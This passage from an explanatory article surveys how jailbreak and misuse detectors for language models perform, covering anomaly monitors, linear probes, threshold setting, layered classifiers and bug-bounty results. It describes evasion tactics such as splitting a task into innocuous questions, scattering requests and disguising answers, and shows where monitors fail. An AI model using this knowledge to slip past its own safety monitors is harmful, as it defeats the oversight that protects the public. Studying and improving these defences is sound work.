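The monitor also flagged 523 of the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, or 15.1%. A flagged conversation was therefore less likely than average to contain a successful jailbreak (36.9% against 42.1%). Pratap and colleagues call the 523 flags false alarms, but these conversations seem to have been failed attacks, which an operator might well want to know about. The 15.1% rate is thus a poor guide to how often the monitor would flag innocent users.

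In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that, once false alarms are rare enough, the cumulative-sum rule has practically the shortest worst-case detection delay of any rule that raises false alarms equally rarely. The proof assumes that the evidence is negative on average before the attack starts and positive on average afterwards. When an attacker splits a task into polite questions, as in conversation B, the evidence stays around zero and the total doesn't tend to rise, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. Even where it applies, the theorem shows only that the rule makes the best use of the scores it receives, however uninformative they are.

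The audit is weaker evidence against conversation monitors in general. Pratap and colleagues chose their own rule for adding up evidence, because the framework they were testing, from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, does not specify one. They report that the original monitor stopped 93% of attacks on its own benchmark, and suggest that the steps in those attacks looked more suspicious. The audit also used a keyword list, which misses any rewording, to score half of its conversations, and a language model to score the rest. Pratap and colleagues publish only the combined result of 12.1%, so one scorer could have done much better than that and the other worse.

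### Measuring unusual meaning

Perplexity depends heavily on wording, but a monitor can also look for unusual meaning. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted a monitor to about 40,000 safe prompts. The monitor embeds each new text with three models and checks how closely the text's neighbourhood in embedding space resembles that of safe prompts. In tests on two collections of offensive language, at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of the safe ones. The best competing safety tools wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%.

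These results are impressive, but the safe texts came from collections of chatbot instructions and the harmful ones from other sources, such as social media posts. A monitor could separate them partly by whether they resemble instructions, much as the older detectors could rely on an irrelevant counter. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer mistaken refusals on a benchmark designed to provoke them, and differences between sources may not explain that reduction. Even so, a 2% false-positive rate is too high for a busy service.

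In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) looked for anomalies in the internal states of six models. Their simpler method breaks each state down into thousands of features, only about a hundred of which are typically active at once. It groups safe prompts with similar features into clusters, then scores a new prompt by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that safe prompts use most.

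Chen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their two methods scored between 0.76 and 0.94, depending on the model, while a simple classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Their methods have the advantage of needing no unsafe examples, but performance became nearly optimal when they used 1% unsafe data for calibration.

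### Machine-made strings and sudden changes in volume

Anomaly monitors remain useful against program-generated attacks, even though newer programs produce more fluent text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 such attacks from five methods and deliberately matched them with harmless prompts of similar perplexity, so that whole-prompt perplexity could not be used to distinguish the attacks from the harmless prompts. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51.

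Alshaalan and Rodrigues then applied the cumulative-sum rule to the tokens of a single prompt. At each token, the detector measures entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about what comes next, and adds its difference from the typical entropy of the operator's system prompt to a running total. A machine-made ending tends to keep the model more uncertain than usual for many tokens in a row, so the total climbs. This raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.91 on six models. The same rule failed in the audit because split-up tasks caused no such shift. They don't claim that their version is optimal, because neighbouring tokens depend on one another and entropy is only a rough substitute for the evidence the proof requires.

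The detector is still too imprecise to block prompts by itself. In a test where half of all prompts were attacks, a fifth of the prompts it flagged on one model were harmless, and on real traffic nearly all of its flags would be false. It works better as the first stage of a cascade. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, it reduced calls to a slower safety classifier by 17% to 22% while preserving detection quality. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a comparison from November, also treats windowed perplexity as a supplement to other detectors.

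Monitoring changes in volume also helps, because totals over hours or days are steadier than the content of individual prompts. An account that usually sends ten requests a day and suddenly sends hundreds of versions of one prompt stands out, even if each version looks ordinary. The same check may reveal that someone is using a customer's stolen credentials. It works less well when attackers split a task among many accounts so that each transcript looks harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this tactic as frequent.

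An unusual volume of requests is weak evidence of misuse, but an operator can respond mildly by slowing the account down. This denies an attacker many of the attempts they need, while a legitimate customer with a sudden rush of work only has to wait until morning.

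## Learned detectors and the choice of threshold

A learned detector trains on both labelled attacks and harmless text, so it usually tells them apart better than an anomaly monitor does. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even a simple classifier of this kind ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones almost perfectly. But an operator has to allow or block each prompt, and a detector that ranks prompts well may still catch few attacks at a false-positive rate the operator can accept.

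### Turning a score into a decision

One of the simplest learned detectors is a linear probe. As a language model processes a prompt *x*, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal states. The probe takes one of these lists, *h*(*x*), multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*

Training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful examples tend to score higher than harmless ones.

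As with an anomaly monitor, the operator can set the threshold τ using only harmless prompts, called the calibration set *C*. It depends on the budget α, the share of harmless prompts the operator is willing to flag:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of *s*(*x*) over all *x* in *C*

If a detector may flag at most 1% of a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold τ is the eleventh-highest score, so that ten prompts exceed it. The threshold therefore depends on the few highest-scoring prompts, and a different sample of 1,000 would give a somewhat different threshold.

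A tester who picks the threshold by looking at the test results makes the detector seem better than it is. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list this among ten common errors in research that uses machine learning for security. They reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences, and every one had at least three of the ten.

### How a high AUROC can hide low detection

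AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Most of the area under it comes from thresholds no operator would use, such as those that flag a third of all harmless prompts.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks. Every attack scores between 70 and 80, while 970 of the harmless prompts score below 70 and the other 30 score above 80. Each attack outscores 970 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.97. If the detector may flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, however, the threshold must be above 80, and the detector catches no attacks. If it may flag 3%, it can catch every attack.

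Detector B gives 60 of the 100 attacks higher scores than any harmless prompt, and scores the other 40 as if they were harmless. Its AUROC is only 0.80 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), but it catches about 60 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Arp and colleagues recommend measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest practical false-positive rate. They found performance measures unsuited to the task in more than half of the papers they reviewed.

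### Five detectors on a false-alarm budget

*Beyond AUROC*, from November 2026, shows that real detectors can behave like Detector A. It tests four detectors that read a model's internal states or related signals, with windowed perplexity for comparison. One is a linear probe. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal.

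The fourth, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it finds the harmless references closest to the new prompt and counts how many harmful ones are even closer. It flags prompts whose counts form an unusual pattern across layers.

The study ran these detectors on four openly available models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and on twelve families of published jailbreaks. It set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. Chance in the choice of those 200 Dolly prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most results were higher. On a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations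 of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

MTK and the probe had both used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they may have given Dolly prompts unusually low scores. That cannot fully explain the result, because perplexity uses no such examples and also went over budget on every model. Real users probably write stranger prompts than the people who compile instruction collections.

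When the researchers reset the thresholds using ToxicChat, the false-alarm rate fell to roughly 5%, but the detectors also caught many attacks less often. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of its apparent success had come from exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate.

Limiting false positives to 1%, which is still too high a rate for a busy service, lowered detection much further. The table gives averages over the twelve attack families on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

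| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

The probe's 41.6% was the best result for any of the four internal detectors on any model. MTK had the highest AUROC but caught fewer than half as many attacks as the probe. Perplexity ranked prompts little better than chance, yet it caught almost as many attacks as MTK, and more on Llama-2. Like Detector B, it was excellent at catching a few kinds of attack. It caught every prompt in one family, whose machine-generated endings are hard to predict, but did poorly on fluent attacks.

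MTK performed very poorly on that same family. On Llama-3, its AUROC for the family was 0.918, but it caught only one prompt in 500 at the 5% budget. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the family while flagging 5.4% of harmless prompts. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the whole family while flagging 7.6% of harmless prompts. An operator who sets the threshold slightly too high can therefore miss almost all of a family of attacks that the detector could have caught.

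### Better detection of one attack at the expense of others

An obvious remedy is to give the detector examples of the attack family it misses. *Beyond AUROC* tried this by replacing 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts built like those in the missed family, then resetting the threshold to meet the 5% budget. The table gives detection before and after the change.

| Model | The targeted family | Average of the other eleven |
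|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

On three models, the change fixed the problem or greatly reduced it, but modestly lowered the average for the other families. On Mistral, it made everything worse. As a control, the researchers also swapped in 200 ordinary harmful prompts. On Llama-2, this lowered the average for the other families by about as much as the new examples had, so the new examples probably did not cause the drop there. On Mistral, the control lowered that average less than the new examples had, to 41.7%.

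With the similarity filter that Alanova and colleagues tested, a new library entry can raise a prompt's score but not lower it. MTK detects unusual patterns among its references, so new references can move any prompt's score in either direction, including the scores of the harmless prompts that determine the threshold. An operator who adds examples of a new jailbreak to such a detector needs to retest it on all the older jailbreaks.

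On Mistral, detection of the troublesome family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which references the researchers randomly drew from the same sources. MTK's published settings were also unusually favourable, giving the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth when compared with runs that used 50 different random seeds. The study does not speculate about why, but anyone relying on a single published run can expect somewhat worse results.

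These figures are weak evidence of the exact detection rates of commercial systems. The four models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, and the probe was trained on only 1,600 examples. The study also had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models, so it does not rank the detectors. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 34 extended their findings to models they had not properly tested. Results can differ even between versions of the same model. In the paper's own tests, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next.

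In another respect the tests were too easy, because the simulated attackers sent published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors. A missed prompt also does not always lead to harm. The researchers read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained help that someone could act on.

### Filters that catch most published jailbreaks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, were more optimistic. They argue that most jailbreak research exaggerates the danger because it tests models without the filters that would normally surround them. They tested ten published jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests, using seven models and six filters. An attack passed only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer, except with GradSafe, which reads only prompts.

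At least one filter could detect nearly every attack method. The most successful attack on GPT-4 Turbo worked 97% of the time without a filter, but five of the six filters let almost none of its prompts through. The best filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which the researchers simply asked whether a text was harmful. No method got more than 6% of its prompts past o3 on either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

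The researchers also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows how the filters handled these pairs without any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 100% | 100% |

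PromptGuard flagged nearly every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detection rate is no evidence that it can distinguish the two. This also weakens the finding that nearly every jailbreak method is detected by at least one filter, because a filter that flags everything would guarantee that result. The results for o3 and LlamaGuard are better evidence. However, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, so it would cost $96,000 a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

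### Why the two studies disagree

Xin and colleagues ran the filters at fixed settings and let the false-positive rate vary, while *Beyond AUROC* fixed the false-positive rate and measured the resulting detection. Both studies included GradSafe. On Llama-2, its average detection was 69.7% at a 5% false-positive rate and 22.0% at 1%, so the same detector can look useful or nearly useless depending only on the false-positive rate chosen.

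The false-positive rates are not directly comparable. Xin and colleagues wrote or collected harmless requests on dangerous topics, which are much easier to mistake for misuse than ordinary users' prompts. A filter that flags 6% of these requests might flag a far smaller share of real traffic.

Their filters also had advantages over the detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, which judged only the prompts. LlamaGuard is a language model trained specifically to classify harmful text, and o3 can reason about a prompt before judging it. Most of the filters also checked the answers. Against one method that disguises requests as programming tasks, LlamaGuard flagged 39% of the prompts sent to GPT-4 Turbo and 77% of the answers, and 21% of the attempts escaped both checks.

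In both studies, a detector's success nevertheless varied greatly from one attack to another. GradSafe caught none of the prompts disguised as programming tasks, even at its looser threshold. Attackers had also designed the jailbreaks in both studies to fool models, without trying to evade any particular filter. The high detection rates that Xin and colleagues report therefore apply only to people who copy published jailbreaks.

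The choice of test prompts makes a large difference too. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a linear probe on prompts from 18 public datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on that. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin also trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset from the model's internal states, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time.

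Arp and colleagues found the same flaw in detectors of malicious Android apps. Researchers often took most of their harmless apps from Google's store and most of their malicious ones from Chinese stores. One detector learned to treat the web address of Google's store as one of the five best signs that an app was harmless. It caught 96.4% of malicious apps in a mixed collection, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

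Fomin compared finished products and found that LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests, close to the figure in the table above, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2, the successor to the filter that flagged everything, flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts and caught 48.5% of jailbreaks. A ProtectAI classifier caught 8% of the instructions planted in documents and other outside material, while a detector from the same company caught 86% of the injections in Shire and Kim's benchmark. None of these products has a single detection rate that an operator can rely on.

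### Harmless uses of alarming words

Many of the false alarms that Xin and colleagues recorded involved requests containing words like "bomb" or "suicide". The filters flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved over recent decades, and another for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. False alarms were most common on topics related to physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. These filters are trained models, not word lists, but they evidently still give a lot of weight to individual words.

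Some of the false positives are debatable. One request labeled harmless is for instructions for accessing a cash machine remotely. A bank technician might need them, but many operators would want to block the request if it came from an anonymous user. Part of the measured false-positive rate may therefore reflect disagreement about what should be blocked.

Raising the threshold does not necessarily solve the problem. Shire and Kim trained one detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, when tested on prompts like those in its training data. It still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. They then tried every threshold on three types of detector, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. Every threshold that kept F1 that high flagged more than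 a fifth of them.

Adding harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts that the researchers had written or selected for the purpose, but many remained on prompts from public collections. The researchers did not test whether adding training prompts from the same kind of public source would help. An operator with access to its own users' prompts could try adding those.

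Retraining can also make an old threshold useless. Shire and Kim trained one of their detectors five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and picked the best threshold for each version. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the model underneath changes

A probe's threshold can fail even if the probe is unchanged, because its scores depend on the internal states of the model it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the model with a later version and changed nothing else. Across 18 tests covering 16 updates of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one.

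In the worst case, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral replaced the base version, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. If an update adds the same amount to every prompt's score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. After the update, false alarms were especially common on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe on another layer of the same model flagged 5.3% of a set of 250 such prompts before the update and 48.0% afterwards.

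A different Mistral update lowered the scores, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC again hardly changed. Operators may take longer to notice this kind of failure, because users complain about mistaken blocks but nobody reports an attack that got through.

An operator can easily correct the false-positive rate after a model update by running its harmless calibration prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold at the same quantile. In nine tests, this brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target (roughly 0.98% to 1.02% for a 1% target). It did not always restore detection. After the worst update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. The operator cannot detect such a loss with harmless prompts alone, so it also has to run a set of labelled attacks through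 every new version.

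## Layered classifiers on inputs and outputs

Different detectors miss different attacks, so operators often run several on each request. An extra detector helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the ones already in place.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But attacks that fool the first check may be unusually difficult ones, and if the second check misses half of those, 5% get past both. In symbols:

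share that gets past both = *m*₁ × *m*₂

Here *m*₁ is the share of attacks that the first check misses, and *m*₂ is the share of those that the second check also misses. A tester has to measure *m*₂ by running the second check on the attacks that got past the first, because testing it on all attacks doesn't reveal *m*₂.

The operator can block a request when either check flags it, or only when both do. The table assumes that each check misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In the last column, half of each check's errors are also made by the other.

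| Rule | Error | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | Attacks missed | 1% | 5% |
| | Harmless requests blocked | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Block only if both flag | Attacks missed | 19% | 15% |
| | Harmless requests blocked | 0.01% | 0.5% |

An operator worried about missed attacks would block whenever either classifier flags a prompt or response, but this rule misses five times as many attacks when the classifiers share errors as when their errors are independent. Requiring both flags nearly eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, but only halves them if half the errors are shared.

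Input and output classifiers can share most of their errors. When Xin and colleagues tested requests disguised as programming tasks, 21% of the attempts escaped both LlamaGuard's prompt check and its answer check. If the two checks' errors had been independent, 14% would have escaped. Checking only the answers would have missed 23%, so checking the prompts as well stopped only two more attempts per hundred.

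That result came from a single classifier applied to two texts. Separate classifiers can also make the same errors if they were trained on the same examples or built from similar language models. Adaptive attackers discard prompts that either check catches and build on those that get past both, so two checks that look independent on a fixed collection of jailbreaks may not be independent against these attackers.

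### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented layered filters for a commercial model. Sharma and colleagues wrote the rules for permitted and forbidden content in ordinary English and call these rules a constitution.

A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. To add variety, the researchers used software to translate and paraphrase the examples, change the system prompts and apply known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They also gave a model descriptions of those techniques and had it invent new attacks, some spread over several turns. For more harmless examples, they used text from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

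Researchers can quickly adapt classifiers trained on synthetic data to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new training data. However, models generate all the synthetic attacks, mostly from techniques that people have already described, so only testing can show how the classifiers handle new techniques.

The input classifier is a language model that reads a description of the task with the whole prompt inserted, then predicts the verdict as the next word.

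The output check scores an answer token by token, and one score above the threshold ends the answer, even if later scores would have been low. Training can reflect this by using the highest score so far instead of each token's own score, but the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer, which makes training unstable. Sharma and colleagues suggested starting with the individual scores and gradually shifting to the highest one.

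### The results of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours, and almost certainly more than 3,000.

To grade the answers, a language model listed the points a detailed answer to each question should contain. No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, nobody got answers to more than six.

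The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules about chemical weapons. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the share of production traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them daily.

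These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the one that refused too much, while the more practical one faced only automated tests. Together, the experiments suggested that a filter could be both robust and practical, but neither experiment showed both properties in the same system.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as first authors. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past separate checks on inputs and outputs by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer.

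The researchers therefore replaced both checks with a single exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates the answer together with the prompt, in small batches as the answer is generated. Storing the calculations for the prompt avoids repeating them for each batch. They used their input classifier as the exchange classifier and found that it needed no special training.

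Paid attackers tested the old and new designs, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The separate checks had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, about half the rate.

The numbers are so small that this difference could easily be luck. If the designs were equally strong, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would still turn up in the smaller test about a quarter of the time. The worst attacks give some further evidence that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four attacks on the separate checks worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

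The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate checks, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The researchers next reduced the cost with a cascade. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is:

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the next version, the first check was a model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the average per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the first check's compute would therefore save far more than reducing the second's by the same proportion.

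The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Newer models and faster software alone cut the cost threefold, so the cascade contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

A first-stage flag only triggers a second check, so the researchers could set the first threshold low. They chose one that caught the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. The threshold has to be that low because the second check never runs on an attack that the first one misses. The cascade blocks only when both checks flag, and the low first threshold limits the extra misses this requirement causes.

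People found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on this system, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. But the researchers report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Hundreds of thousands of attempts in a bounty programme can evidently miss a weakness that more skilled attackers can find.

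### Reading the model's internal states

The final version replaced the first check with a linear probe on the protected model's internal states. The model already computes those states, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's state, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

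A probe that checks an answer while the model writes it is difficult to train because the labels describe whole exchanges. If two answers have the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would treat that opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a 50% chance of being harmful.

The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not condemn a whole answer. They then gave each position *t* in the answer a weight that depends on its averaged score *z*ₜ:

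weight at *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*ₛ) over all positions *s*)

If three positions in a harmful answer have averaged scores of −2, −2 and 3, the first two each get less than 1% of the weight, and the third gets almost 99%. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest score, so training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. This is appropriate because a single false alarm can interrupt an answer.

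The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers whose work they had not used in training. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did better than the small classifier used as the first check and nearly as well as the larger second one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. None of the attackers had been trying to get past the probe, so the 1.4% rate is weak evidence of how it would perform against someone who was.

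The probe and the larger classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, and their errors overlapped less, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and took less compute. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair by looking at the test results, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

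### Combining the scores

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted sum of both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 1.0 and the classifier gives it −0.5, the final score is 0.55 − 0.225 = 0.325, so the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have let through. If the classifier is much more confident that the exchange is harmless and gives it −2, the final score is −0.35 and the answer continues. Unlike a rule that counts flags, a weighted sum accounts for how confident each check is.

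Through December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without affecting users. Of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500 based on the final score. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the compute formula reduces to 0.055 × 1, about an eighth of the previous cascade's 0.43. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction.

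Their comparison of the four systems takes the cost of the separate checks as 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
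| Probe, then weighted score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row's refusal rate is much lower than the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025 because the row describes a later version of the separate checks. If that version still added about as much computing as the 2025 system did, the final version would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. Even if the final system were no stronger than the separate checks, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across their tests would come from the final test. The researchers also changed the conditions before the last two tests, replacing four of the eight questions, changing the rewards and giving the attackers practice questions with marking schemes. Some of those changes should have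 helped the attackers, which makes the final result a little more impressive.

Nobody got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The attackers worked on it for an estimated 1,736 hours, less than one person's full-time work for a year, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The test is good evidence that a casual user will fail to break the system, but weaker evidence about a well-funded group, especially since experts had broken the previous version.

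The low refusal rates are also encouraging, because they come from real users. The researchers set the first two systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than that in production. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on a curated collection of instructions produced far too many false alarms on real prompts. Setting thresholds on real conversations probably helped, although Anthropic's users may also ask fewer alarming questions than WildChat's.

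### What disguise costs the attacker

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. The researchers tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would get 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

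This loss matters most to someone who needs many correct answers in a row. If each answer is right 74.2% of the time and errors are independent, eight answers in a row will be right about 9% of the time. At 49% accuracy, that falls to about 0.3%. An expert who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again would lose much less, so disguise is a bigger obstacle for novices.

The gap between 32.3% and 49% shows that some disguises reduce the model's performance far less than others, and the researchers expect attackers to find better ones. More capable models may also cope better with disguise. Operators therefore can't rely on this performance loss as a permanent defence, and should measure it again for each new model and kind of attack.

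When OpenAI judges how serious a jailbreak is, testers first check whether it produces anything the company's policies forbid, then measure how much it reduces the model's ability. By that standard, a jailbreak that produces forbidden but useless answers is considered minor. This makes sense for weapons, where the answers have to work to cause harm, but less sense for material that is harmful in itself, such as abusive images.

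### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar arrangement, a monitor that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its first tier is a set of fast classifiers that detect only whether a conversation is about one of those subjects. Some analyze the text and others analyze the model's internal states, and a flag from any of them sends the material to the second tier. There, a reasoning model trained for the purpose identifies which category of threat, if any, the response belongs to, and the system blocks high-risk responses.

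Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's screens for a subject, such as biology. Recognising a question about viruses is much easier than recognising a malicious one, so a subject classifier can use little compute and still miss little that is openly about biology. However, the second tier then has to check every biology question, including those from pharmacists and students, and on a service for biologists it would have to check nearly everything. A prompt that disguises its subject can also get past a subject classifier, which may be why OpenAI added classifiers that run on internal states.

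For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs a further check while the model is answering. If the model's internal states suggest that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer then resumes or stops. A false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly. OpenAI trains new versions of these classifiers for each model.

The company also trains the model to refuse biological requests, and does this separately from the classifiers to make their failures less correlated. The system card doesn't measure how well this works, and the layers still enforce similar policies.

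OpenAI is less worried about one harmful answer getting past its filters than about a series of them. It assumes that someone trying to make a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help with several steps, so a filter that usually works could still stop the project. This reasoning holds if the filter has a separate chance to block each answer, but not if the person has a universal jailbreak, because the same method then works every time.

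### Outside tests of the layers

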